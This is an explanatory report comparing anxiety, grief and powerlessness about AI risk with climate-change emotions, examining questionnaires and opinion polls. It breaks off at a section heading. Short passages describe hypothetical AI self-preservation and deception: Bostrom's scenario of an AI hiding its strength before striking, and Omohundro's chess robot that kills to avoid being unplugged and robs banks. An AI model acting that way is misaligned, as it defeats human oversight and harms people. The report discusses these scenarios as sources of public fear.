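# Anxiety, grief and powerlessness about AI risk, compared with emotional responses to climate change

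## What people fear from AI, and the vocabulary borrowed from climate psychology

Many people report fear, sadness or helplessness about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. Philosophers and psychologists began naming similar feelings about environmental damage in the early 2000s, when they started to describe how mines, droughts and a warming climate affect people's state of mind. Writers on AI have since adopted much of that vocabulary. Whether the findings also apply to AI depends first on what people are afraid of, because a designer who expects to lose her job and a student who expects human extinction may both call themselves anxious about AI.

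### Jobs, deception and loss of control

AI risk, broadly defined, is any harm that people expect from AI. Some of these harms are personal, above all the loss of a job or a trade. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the exposed group was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed them. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no displacement across the whole economy, and they say their data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

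Layoff counts are also hard to interpret. Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 corporate layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, and 1,265 in October. So far, graduates looking for a first job have stronger grounds for this fear than workers with twenty years' experience.

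Other harms are social because they damage people's trust in phone calls and the news. Deception is the clearest example. Voice cloning, deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) and machine-written messages have made financial scams more convincing, and older Americans face growing losses, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) reported. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in the previous year, according to an FBI figure cited in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026).

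The largest fear is that people will lose control of AI systems. This fear overlaps with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI system that can improve itself prepares in secret and strikes against humanity once it is strong enough to stop hiding. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *AI Anxiety*, call such scenarios misleading, but they also warn that poorly constrained AI can escape human control and that switching it off will be more disruptive the more people depend on it. Such dependence is easier to picture in 2026 than it was in 2017. Lichtenberg reports that a quarter of American workplaces use AI and another 28 percent expect to within six months.

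### What each feeling responds to

Everyday speech runs the feelings together. They come apart once one asks what each of them responds to.

| Term | What it responds to | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | A danger that is present or close | Smoke from a wildfire reaches the street | A manager tells a team that software will take over its work next month |
| Worry | An uncertain future, in the form of repeated thoughts | A farmer keeps calculating whether the well will last | A parent keeps wondering which degree will still lead to a job |
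| Anxiety | An uncertain future, felt as apprehension and bodily tension as well as worry | Unease after each report of record heat, with no particular danger in view | Unease after each new AI system, with no particular harm in view |
| Grief | A loss | The glacier above a village has gone | A translator no longer gets the work she loved |
| Hopelessness | A future that seems certain to be bad | "It is too late to stop the warming" | "This ends badly whatever governments do" |
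| Powerlessness | A lack of control over the outcome | "Nothing my neighbors and I do will matter" | "A few companies will decide this without us" |

This report distinguishes anxiety, worry and grief as the clinical psychologists Comtesse, Ertl and colleagues do in *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* (2021). They describe anxiety as an adaptive response to possible future threats that combines unpleasant feelings, physical arousal and worry, which is the thought component. Grief is a response to separation or loss, and its central feature is yearning for the lost person, place or thing.

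Fear and anxiety are harder to distinguish. Panu Pihkala, who studies climate emotions at the University of Helsinki, treats anxiety as the vaguer of the two, but says global threats tend to mix them because the danger is real but not always imminent. People do distinguish them when an interviewer offers both words. In a 2019 survey of more than 2,000 Finns, which Pihkala helped prepare, 31 percent reported fear about climate change, 25 percent anxiety and 34 percent grief (Pihkala, 2021, *Eco-anxiety*).

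Anxiety does not have to be paralyzing. Pihkala uses anxiety researcher Charlie Kurth's term "practical anxiety" for an uneasy uncertainty that leads someone to look for more information and reconsider what to do. In a later essay, *What Can Eco-Anxiety Teach Us About Finding Meaning* (2026), Pihkala describes anxiety at its most basic as a natural response to perceived threats and uncertainty.

Even specialists sometimes confuse hopelessness with powerlessness. Comtesse and colleagues illustrate hopelessness with the thought "it doesn't make a difference what I do", but that thought expresses powerlessness. Someone can believe it and still expect engineers or governments to solve the problem. Conversely, the head of an AI company may expect a bad outcome despite having more influence than almost anyone.

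### How climate psychology named its subject

Solastalgia is the homesickness people feel while they are still at home. Glenn Albrecht, an environmental philosopher at the University of Newcastle in Australia, was known locally as a conservation advocate, and residents of the Upper Hunter region phoned him for help against open-cut coal mines and power station pollution. By the late 1990s the mines covered more than 500 square kilometers, he recalls in The Conversation's *The age of solastalgia*. The callers' distress resembled homesickness, though they had not moved. Albrecht (2005), in *‘Solastalgia’*, describes how he and his wife considered candidate words and came to "nostalgia", which doctors once regarded as a disease of soldiers and others far from home. In 2003 he modeled the new word on it, combining solace, desolation and the ending that means pain.

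Albrecht's callers described a damaged landscape, but they also felt that they had no say in what was happening to them, and he counted this powerlessness among the sources of their distress. In *Solastalgia*, Albrecht and colleagues (2007) also found that a sense of lacking control made people's distress worse, both in the mining district and in drought-stricken parts of rural New South Wales.

Albrecht ties solastalgia to directly experiencing the transformation of one's physical home, a condition he relaxes only for people who regard the whole earth as their home. The possible causes he lists extend beyond nature to war, rapid institutional change and the gentrification of old city districts. He also remarks that new technologies can transform surroundings faster than people adapt, which seems to invite an extension to AI. A data center built beside a village would fit his definition,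 but a chatbot that takes over a translator's work would stretch it a good deal.

Ecological grief is a newer and broader term. In *Ecological grief as a mental health response to climate change-related loss* (2018), Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis drew on their research in northern Canada and the Australian Wheatbelt to argue that grief is a "natural and legitimate response" to ecological loss. They define ecological grief there, and again in Discard Studies' *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (2018), as grief over "experienced or anticipated" losses in nature, such as when a species dies out or a landscape that matters to people is destroyed. In 2021, Comtesse and colleagues noted that the evidence still consisted mostly of interviews.

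The same psychologists disagree with Cunsolo and Ellis over the word "anticipated". They would reserve grief for losses that have already occurred, and expect anxiety to be the main reaction to future ones. They allow that the thought of a future occasion can make someone feel a present loss, as when a parent realizes that he will never teach his children to ski on the mountain where he learned. This disagreement matters more for AI than for glaciers, because the gravest losses that people fear from AI are all in the future. Under Cunsolo and Ellis's wording, people can already feel grief for those losses, usually called anticipatory grief, but under the narrower wording most of what they feel is anxiety, even if they call it grief.

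Climate anxiety entered peer-reviewed journals around the mid-2010s, according to Early Childhood Matters (2024). Most of the research is more recent still. When Clara Kühner of the University of Leipzig and her colleagues pooled 94 studies in 2025, they found that 81 of them had appeared after 2020. Dunne (2025), in *What is ‘climate anxiety’?*, an explainer for the news site Carbon Brief, sets out the two definitions on which Kühner's team relied. One, from a 2023 paper, is "persistent anxiety (apprehensiveness) and worry about climate change". The other dates from 2020, when the American Psychological Association used "eco-anxiety" for "any anxiety or worry about climate change and its effects". (Other writers use eco-anxiety for distress about environmental damage in general.)

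Kühner's team treated the two definitions as compatible and adopted a broad reading that covers both. But the difference between "persistent" and "any" matters a lot when estimating how many people have climate anxiety. Someone who sleeps badly for one night after a film about floods has climate anxiety under the 2020 wording but not under the 2023 one. A 2017 definition that Pihkala quotes, "a chronic fear of environmental doom", is stricter than either. Some questionnaires go further and count only worry that impairs daily life.

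Research on climate anxiety is also concentrated in Europe, where 56 of the 94 studies came from. Only one came from Africa. Charles Ogunbode, a psychologist at the University of Nottingham, told Dunne that the concept may not be especially useful outside Western cultures. He pointed to research in which anger and grief were more prominent in Turkey, and young people in three African countries mostly felt something like helpless pessimism. AI researchers who reuse a climate questionnaire also adopt its emphasis on anxiety.

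### How "AI anxiety" entered the literature

The phrase "AI anxiety" has a separate origin. Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo introduced it to the research literature in a 2017 article in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, and the article cites no climate psychology. They used the phrase to mean fear of out-of-control AI, not fear of losing work. Unlike Cunsolo and Ellis on grief, they thought that most of this anxiety rested on misunderstanding.

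Johnson and Verdicchio trace the misunderstanding to three errors. The first, which they call sociotechnical blindness, is focusing on the program and neglecting the people and institutions around it. A trading program, for example, affects nothing until someone installs it in a stock exchange where people care about money. The second is confusion about autonomy. Engineers may call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it moves about in response to its sensors, and lay listeners then imagine that it has free will and interests of its own. The third is imagining the endpoint of technological development without considering the many human decisions along the way.

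Johnson and Verdicchio's test case is a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro, in which a robot built to win at chess kills to avoid being unplugged and robs banks to buy chess books. They reply that "drive" and "self-protection" are metaphors when applied to a machine, and that somebody must have given this robot the equipment to kill. This reply is weaker than they suggest, because Omohundro's argument requires only a system that selects whatever actions raise its score, not one with humanlike desires. The danger could also be real even if it can arise only after a long series of human choices, though those choices would determine who is responsible. Their examples of machine autonomy are also dated. Writing five years before the release of ChatGPT, they had in mind the vacuum cleaner and AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go.

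Their article is mostly about error, but they conclude with much the same view. They write that anxiety about AI is justified, provided it is directed at the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough, rather than at the software.

People now use "AI anxiety" much more broadly than their definition. In *'I think I have AI anxiety'*, Blashki (2026) describes a patient who said nearly those words, and uses the term for everything from job fears to existential dread.

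### The nuclear precedent

Dread of a technology that could end human life predates the literature on both climate anxiety and AI anxiety. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist active in the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, later extended his account of nuclear dread to climate change, and Pihkala follows him. Both threats raise the possibility of human extinction, and both call for what Lifton terms witnessing professionals, experts who use their standing to tell the public what they know. In a 2022 discussion with Carroll about the war in Ukraine, Lifton argued that some nuclear fear is appropriate, that complacency comes from psychic numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel", and that protest movements help people overcome this numbing. Pihkala also takes from him the idea that paralyzing anxiety can turn into an "anxiety of responsibility".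 Public dread has moved between these threats before. In 1989 a *Los Angeles Times* article, quoted in *Eco-Anxiety Rising*, declared that environmental cataclysm was replacing nuclear holocaust as civilization's most frightening menace. More recently, researchers have described a sharp resurgence of nuclear anxiety among children, according to the University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children’s Nuclear Anxiety*. Extinction through AI, like nuclear war, has not happened, whereas climate damage is already accumulating. But many people who dread AI also work with it every day, which is not true of nuclear weapons.

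### Efficacy and salience

Two further terms, personal and collective efficacy, concern what people do with a feeling. Efficacy is the belief that one can carry out an action and that the action would work. Suppose cars speed past a primary school. A father who believes that he can walk his daughter to the gate and that this keeps her safe has personal efficacy. If he believes that two hundred parents with a petition would get a crossing built, he has collective efficacy, even if he doubts that a letter from him alone would move the town council. People can also believe they are able to act but doubt that it would work, as when parents can easily sign a petition but suspect the council will ignore it. Someone who feels powerless lacks both personal and collective efficacy.

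Pihkala lists a sense of efficacy as a source of resilience for people who work on sustainability, although they suffer more eco-anxiety than others. With AI, a sense of efficacy depends largely on which harm a person has in mind. Anyone can agree on a password with relatives to guard against cloned voices, but it is far less clear what one person could do about human extinction.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people consider important. The father may worry about the cars every morning and yet answer "rents" when a pollster asks for the town's most serious problem. Traffic then has low salience for him, although his worry is strong. The American elections of November 2026 show how hard salience is to interpret with AI. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that data centers, the large computer halls on which AI runs, became a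 central issue in some state and local races, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against their development. Job fears fed part of this opposition. But voters were also objecting to electricity and water use, and the issue served as a proxy for the cost of living, so a high rank for data centers is weak evidence of where the same voters would rank loss of control.

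## Questionnaires that measure anxiety about AI and about climate

In many studies of AI anxiety, a designer who fears for her job and a student who expects human extinction would fill in the same questionnaire, and each would receive a single score. The meaning of that score depends on the statements the researchers chose. Climate researchers face the same difficulty, but their questionnaires mostly concern distress about one threat, while the AI questionnaires range from unease about reading a manual to fear of a machine revolt.

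### How researchers build a scale

A psychological scale is a set of statements, called items, that respondents rate, often on a five- or seven-point range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score. They use several items because a single answer may depend on odd wording or a passing mood, and these effects tend to cancel out over ten or twenty answers. Items on a common theme form a subscale, which has its own score.

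A scale is reliable if its items give consistent results. The usual index of this, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items, k, and on their average correlation with one another, r. In its standardized form:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight items with an average correlation of 0.5 give 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A value very close to 1 can be a bad sign, because the items may repeat one question in slightly different words.

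Factor analysis shows which items belong together. It assumes that people's answers reflect a few traits, called factors, that nobody can observe directly. Each item has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If two items depend on the same factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Analysts look for a small number of factors that reproduces the observed correlations reasonably well, and careful analysts then test the result on answers from other people.

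None of this establishes validity, which means that a scale measures what it is named for. Twenty good questions about fear of spiders would make a reliable scale with a single clear factor, but it would still measure fear of spiders if someone titled it "climate anxiety".

### The AI Anxiety Scale

Wang and Wang published the AI Anxiety Scale in 2019, and researchers have since used it with nurses, doctors, musicians and many other groups. Respondents rate 21 items from 1 to 7, so totals run from 21 to 147. The items quoted in the table appear in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*.

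| Group | Items | Sample item | Other matters in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" | Taking a class, reading a manual, failing to keep up |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" | Dependence, laziness, robots taking work, AI replacing humans |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Fear that people may misuse an AI product | Unspecified problems, products that get out of control and malfunction, robot autonomy |
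| AI configuration | 3 | "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" | Finding humanlike robots intimidating, or scary for no clear reason |

No item mentions extinction, and none concerns governments, elections, war or the companies that build AI. Only the three items on products getting out of control, robot autonomy and AI replacing humans come close to the fear of losing control. They account for 18 of the 126 points between the lowest and highest totals. The eight learning items account for 48, so someone who is anxious about learning new software can score far higher than someone who fears human extinction.

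The learning items also overlap heavily. Their alpha in the original research was 0.974, according to *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a November 2026 study of nursing students. By the formula above, eight items with that alpha have an average correlation of about 0.82, so the total in effect counts one question eight times.

*Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* (Du, 2026) used the scale to survey 453 music students at five institutions in eastern China between May and July 2026. Their average score was 83.85, close to the 84 that someone would score by giving the middle answer to every item. That average could reflect widespread indifference, or a mixture of calm about software and alarm about jobs. Students with higher scores were less optimistic about their careers (a correlation of −0.46), which is unsurprising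 because the scale has six items on replacement and dependence.

Totals from different studies are hard to combine because researchers use different versions of the scale. The nursing students had five answers to choose from instead of seven, so their maximum was 105. Another version has 16 items instead of 21. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (Kahraman, Yüceler Kaçmaz and Akutay, 2026) reviews nine studies of 1,877 health professionals, most of them nurses in Türkiye, and pools the five that reported usable scores, which covered 926 people. The three studies with 16 items had averages of 43.4, 46.1 and 57.6, and the two with 21 items had 73.1 and 76.3. The paper also analyzes the two versions as subgroups, but its main result combines them into a pooled average of 59.26 (95 percent confidence interval 40.54 to 77.97), which it calls a moderate level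 of anxiety.

That figure has no clear meaning because the forms have different ranges. A total of 59 is 30 percent of the way up the 21-item form with seven answers, 45 percent of the way up the same form with five answers, and 67 percent of the way up a 16-item form with five answers. Differences other than chance accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation between the studies, and the length of the form must explain a good part of that. One of the reviewed studies is more informative because it followed the same 47 operating-room nurses through a course on AI and robotic nursing. Their anxiety rose afterwards. The study had no control group, but the result is a reason to doubt that instruction always calms people.

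Researchers disagree about what the scale's "sociotechnical blindness" subscale measures, although its items are internally consistent (alpha = 0.917). Johnson and Verdicchio used the term to mean forgetting the people around the program, but someone who fears that people will misuse AI is not forgetting them. Du describes the subscale as anxiety about sociotechnical risks, while Kahraman and colleagues describe it as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI applications. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings and uses three items instead of four.

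### Threat, existential anxiety and machine revolt

Other researchers have tried to specify the danger more closely in their AI questionnaires. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) distinguished threat from fear. They defined a threat as something a person judges capable of doing harm, and held that fear may follow if the person sees no good way of coping. They wrote twelve items with blanks for the setting. On a scale from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"), respondents rated how threatening they found an AI application that recognizes something, predicts something, recommends an action or decides on one.

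In autumn 2019, Kieslich and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 891 members of a German online panel, randomly assigning each to answer about AI in lending, hiring or medicine. The average score was 1.84 for AI that detects diseases, 4.02 for AI that decides on a treatment, 4.14 for AI that decides on loans and 4.44 for AI that decides whom to hire. People were much less troubled when a human still made the decision. The averages do not represent Germany as a whole, since 82 percent of the participants had the highest school-leaving certificate, and they predate ChatGPT by three years.

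The method remains more useful than the numbers, because researchers can fill the blanks with new AI tasks. It also measures feeling afraid, frightened or anxious with three items that are separate from the threat ratings. But researchers cannot use the blanks to cover human extinction, because each item concerns a task that somebody gives to an AI system.

In the Saudi study *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) followed the theologian Paul Tillich, for whom existential anxiety concerns death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. This sense of "existential" differs from the one in "existential risk". The researchers put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each of the 13 yes-or-no items in an existing questionnaire on Tillich's themes. Between July and December 2023 they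 collected answers from 300 adults through social media, excluding anyone previously diagnosed with a mental disorder.

They reported fear of death in 96 percent of participants, anxiety about meaninglessness in 92.7 percent and fear of condemnation in 93 percent. These figures are weak evidence of anxiety about AI. Many people fear death for reasons unrelated to AI, and no comparison group answered the same items without the prefix. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Participants also seem to have been counted as having a concern if either a positively or a negatively worded item indicated it, which raises the percentages.

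The published answers also look odd. According to the item table, 247 of the 300 participants rejected the statement "I know life has meaning". Perhaps the prefix confused them, or perhaps the table shows answers after the researchers reversed the scoring. Neither explanation fits the group averages, which imply an overall mean of about 8.8 out of 13. The item table gives 9.6 if it shows the original answers and 6.4 if it shows reversed ones. The study therefore cannot support its conclusion that apprehension about humanity's future under AI is widespread.

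A larger survey, Uğur and Dursun's *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), does cover loss of control directly. Between July and October 2024, Uğur and Dursun gave 1,151 adults 63 items adapted from earlier scales, each with five possible answers, online and on paper. They looked for factors in the responses of 806 people, tested the results on the other 345, and arrived at nine dimensions. One of these, "cybernetic revolt fear", consists of three items such as "AI may one day act against human control."

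The average for revolt was 3.03, almost exactly the middle of the range and slightly above the 2.88 for job replacement. General AI anxiety averaged 3.70. Discomfort with using AI directly was lowest, at 2.79. People who used AI scored slightly higher than non-users on general anxiety and on suspicion of surveillance and misuse. Some people are evidently both familiar with AI and worried about it, which a single total score would not show.

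The nine dimensions call for some caution. Two of them, confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, are not anxieties, and willingness to learn had the highest average of the nine, 4.03. General AI anxiety, job replacement and sociotechnical blindness all draw on Wang and Wang's scale, so it is unsurprising that sociotechnical blindness predicts general anxiety. The statistics are also inconsistent. Before a factor analysis, researchers check that the items correlate, using a test that has one degree of freedom for each pair of items. Sixty-three items make 1,953 pairs, but Uğur and Dursun report 190 degrees of freedom, the number for twenty items.

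The revolt item has another weakness as a measure of fear, because it measures a belief. A person may agree that AI might one day act against human control without feeling anxious about it.

### What the climate scales measure

Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published the first climate anxiety scale, the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, in 2020. According to Gago's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, *A Conceptual and Psychometric Examination of Climate Anxiety*, they drew on scientific papers and blogs in which people described their reactions to climate change, and adapted items from clinical scales on rumination (going over the same thoughts repeatedly) and on difficulties in daily life. The scale has 13 items in two subscales. One covers impairment of thought and feeling, with items on poor sleep, nightmares and crying. The other covers impairment of daily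 functioning, such as trouble with work or with enjoying other people's company.

A high score means that worry about climate change has started to interfere with life. This is a much stricter criterion than the American Psychological Association's "any anxiety or worry", and none of the 13 items simply measures whether the respondent is worried. The subscales correlated at 0.78 and 0.84 in the two original studies, and later researchers have found one, two or three factors.

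Gago and colleagues pooled 25 studies with 15,944 participants and found a correlation of −0.30 between scores on the climate scale and psychological wellbeing. The correlation was stronger when the wellbeing questionnaire measured symptoms such as depression or anxiety instead of positive states. Gago suggests this may be because the questionnaires have overlapping content. Someone who sleeps badly and blames climate change for it will score higher on both a climate scale and a depression scale.

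The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, which Teaghan Hogg and colleagues published in 2021, covers other environmental crises as well as climate change. Hogg's team initially modeled it on a clinical questionnaire for generalized anxiety disorder. Its 13 items form four subscales: emotional symptoms, rumination, behavioral symptoms, and anxiety about one's own impact on the planet. Respondents report how often they have had each experience during the past two weeks, which lets researchers track whether someone's anxiety is rising or falling. The team developed the scale in Australia and New Zealand, where correlations between the subscales ranged from 0.26 to 0.75, so a person can ruminate a great deal and still work and sleep normally.

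Critics complain that this field has too many scales under different names. To find out whether the scales measure one underlying trait, Gago, Rebecca Sargisson and Taciano Milfont gave 129 items from these and other climate questionnaires to 305 Americans recruited through Amazon's online job market and 143 psychology students in New Zealand. All the items had the same seven answer options, and the researchers calculated 16 scores for each person. Among the Americans, the median correlation between scores was 0.87, and a single factor explained 82 percent of the variance. Among the students, the figures were 0.65 and 64 percent.

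The American answers are suspect, as Gago acknowledges. The researchers had discarded 470 of 775 responses because of bots, duplicates and carelessness. Even in the remaining responses, people who reported severe impairment from climate anxiety also tended to report contempt for the subject (a correlation of 0.85). Presumably many of them chose high numbers regardless of the statement. Among the students, that correlation was close to zero, as one would expect.

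The student sample is therefore the better guide, and in it the main anxiety scales largely measure the same thing. Clayton and Karazsia's Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which measures impairment, correlated at 0.85 with the Hogg scale. Its correlations with other climate emotions were weaker, at 0.52 for sorrow, 0.49 for anger and 0.44 for powerlessness. The last figure means that the scale and powerlessness share only about 19 percent of their variance. Gago also cites a 2023 study in which a broad scale of climate distress barely correlated with the Climate Change Anxiety Scale's two subscales. The evidence supports a common trait of climate anxiety, but not the use of an anxiety score to measure grief or powerlessness.

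There is less evidence that a common trait underlies different anxieties about AI. Uğur and Dursun's nine dimensions correlated at only 0.15 to 0.61 even though they came from one questionnaire, but two of the nine did not measure anxiety. Knowing that someone fears an AI revolt may not help much in predicting how they feel when a chatbot opens on their screen.

### Two equally worried people

Maya, a hypothetical student who expects human extinction, uses AI every day, enjoys it and has no fear of robots. On the AI Anxiety Scale, she gives the lowest answer to all eight learning items (8 points) and all three robot items (3 points). In the job group, she gives a 7 to the item about AI replacing humans and modest answers to the other five (20 points in all). In the sociotechnical group, she gives three 7s and a 6 (27 points). Her total of 58 is more than a standard deviation below the average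 of Du's music students.

Her uncle thinks talk of extinction is silly, but he hates learning new software and finds humanlike robots creepy. He answers 6 on each of the eleven items about learning and robots and 2 on each of the other ten, for a total of 86. By this measure, he is more anxious than she is.

Maya's brother Jonas is as worried about climate collapse as she is about AI, and he too works and sleeps well. Answers on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale normally run from 1 for "never" to 5 for "almost always". Jonas answers 1 to ten items and 3 to the three about brooding on his own reactions, for a total of 19. Answers on the Hogg scale normally run from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Jonas reports frequent worry and rumination, some anxiety about his own impact and no behavioral symptoms, for a total of 17.

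| Person and scale | Total | Possible range | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, AI Anxiety Scale | 58 | 21 to 147 | 29% |
| Jonas, Climate Change Anxiety Scale | 19 | 13 to 65 | 12% |
| Jonas, Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale | 17 | 0 to 39 | 44% |

The raw totals are not comparable because the ranges differ. The last column corrects for that by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the width of the range, but the adjusted scores are still not comparable. Maya's score is more than twice Jonas's score on the first climate scale and much lower than his score on the other. The two could be equally frightened. Her score is low because most of the items concern things she does not fear, while his is low on the first climate scale because he functions well.

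Real respondents' scores also depend on which scale they answer. Gago's New Zealand students averaged 0.71 on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, 1.53 on the Hogg scale, 2.82 on another measure of climate anxiety and 3.45 on climate sorrow, all scored from 0 to 6. If the choice of items can change one group's average this much among climate measures alone, a gap between an AI score and a climate score does not show which threat disturbs people more.

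Comparing levels of anxiety about AI and climate would require the same items with only the threat changed, such as "I have slept badly because of climate change" and "I have slept badly because of AI". Researchers would then have to test whether the items work the same way for both threats (measurement invariance). Kieslich and colleagues ran this kind of test across loans, hiring and medicine. The loadings matched, but one of the twelve items had a different baseline in one setting, and they had to allow for that before comparing averages, so researchers can't assume that items will work the same way for AI and climate. Correlations don't require comparable totals, so a Canadian study of students who completed both kinds of scale can still show whether those who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

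### What a scale for AI risk would need

A valid scale for anxiety about AI risk would have to name the harms and score them separately. Items on job loss, deception, loss of human control and extinction could then distinguish the designer from the student. The scale would also need a separate subscale for discomfort with using AI, or it would not measure what Maya's uncle feels. It should also cover political fears, such as that a few companies will decide how AI develops or that governments will use it to control their citizens.

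The scale would also need separate items for beliefs and feelings, such as how likely a person thinks extinction is and how often she has felt afraid of it in the past two weeks. Impairment should have its own score, since a well-founded worry can be strong without being disabling. Grief, anger and powerlessness should be scored separately too, because they correlate only loosely with anxiety in the climate data. Researchers would have to check the scale against a measure of general anxiety to make sure that high scorers are not just people who worry about everything.

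Some suitable items exist. *Suspicious of AI?*, a 2025 study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, measured participants' fear for themselves and fear for society separately, with three items each. One item on society reads "because of AI, I worry that something bad is going to happen to society". Other items covered losing control over one's life and feeling powerless because of AI. These are much closer to Maya's state of mind than questions about manuals, though "something bad" could mean unemployment or extinction. A five-item attitude scale that Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published in 2021 does mention the destruction of humankind, but its fear score combines that item with two others, one of them about job losses.

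No dedicated scale for anxiety about existential risk from AI appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, although new AI questionnaires appear so often that one could easily be missed. Several recent ones concern other things. *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (October 2025) shares its name with Wang and Wang's instrument but measures researchers' unease about using AI in academic writing. *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety* (2026), a study from India, left out rural residents and included Wang and Wang's questionnaire among its tools, which is a normal way to check a new scale against an established one. But Wang and Wang's questionnaire leaves out extinction, so researchers who judge new scales by their agreement with it will tend to favor scales that leave out extinction too.

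## Opinion polls: how common worry about AI is, and how it compares with worry about climate

Researchers usually give anxiety scales to students, nurses or volunteers, so the scores are a poor guide to how common a feeling is in a whole country. Pollsters question a cross-section of the population, but they rarely ask more than one or two questions about feelings. About half of American adults say they are more concerned than excited about AI, and about four in ten people in the United Kingdom say they are afraid of it. It is harder to tell whether worry about climate change is more common, because pollsters have mostly asked different people different questions about the two topics.

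A poll's reliability depends heavily on how the pollster finds respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster picks telephone numbers or addresses at random, so almost every adult has a known chance of selection. The margin of error then indicates how far chance could have shifted the result. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often for small rewards, and the company selects among these volunteers until it has the right numbers of women, young people and so on. Statistical weights can correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes someone join a survey panel. This matters for polls about AI because people who fill in online surveys for points are probably more at ease with computers than people who don't.

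### How people say they feel about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults much the same question since 2021. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The latest round, in June 2026, surveyed 3,488 members of the center's randomly recruited panel and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

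| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognizing speech, but the change of wording cannot explain the rise, because the 2022 question used the present wording and produced nearly the same result as in 2021. The overall figure has hardly moved since 2023, even though AI systems have advanced enormously, so the series does not support the idea that people grow steadily more worried as AI improves.

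The question measures which of two feelings is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and has no enthusiasm for it gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying about it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoided this problem by asking about concern and excitement separately. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,397 American adults between March 19 and 23. Asked "How concerned are you about AI", 38 percent answered "very concerned" and 42 percent "somewhat concerned". In answer to a separate question, 35 percent said they were very or somewhat excited. The three figures add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of adults must be both concerned and excited.

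*AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026) used the word "afraid", which neither of the previous polls did. In April 2026, Opinium asked 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". Forty-one percent agreed, including the 14 percent of all respondents who agreed strongly, and 28 percent disagreed. More people, 69 percent, were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, including 28 percent who were very worried. Among parents of children under 30, half were worried about what AI would do to their child's career. Opinium polls through online panels, so these results are less reliable than Quinnipiac's, but the question about fear is one of the plainest that any pollster has put to a national sample.

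Anger seems to be growing faster than worry. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that half of American adults said they were worried about AI in the summer of 2026, while the share who said they were angry had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent. The levels are uncertain because the researchers surveyed 5,154 people through a market research company and did not use a probability sample. The rise in anger is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same series of surveys, though the people who volunteer for such surveys may also have changed.

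International figures on feelings are scarcer. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 52 percent of people across many countries said in 2025 that AI products and services made them nervous. Nervousness about a product is closer to what the AI Anxiety Scale measures than to dread about the future.

### Expecting harm without reporting a feeling

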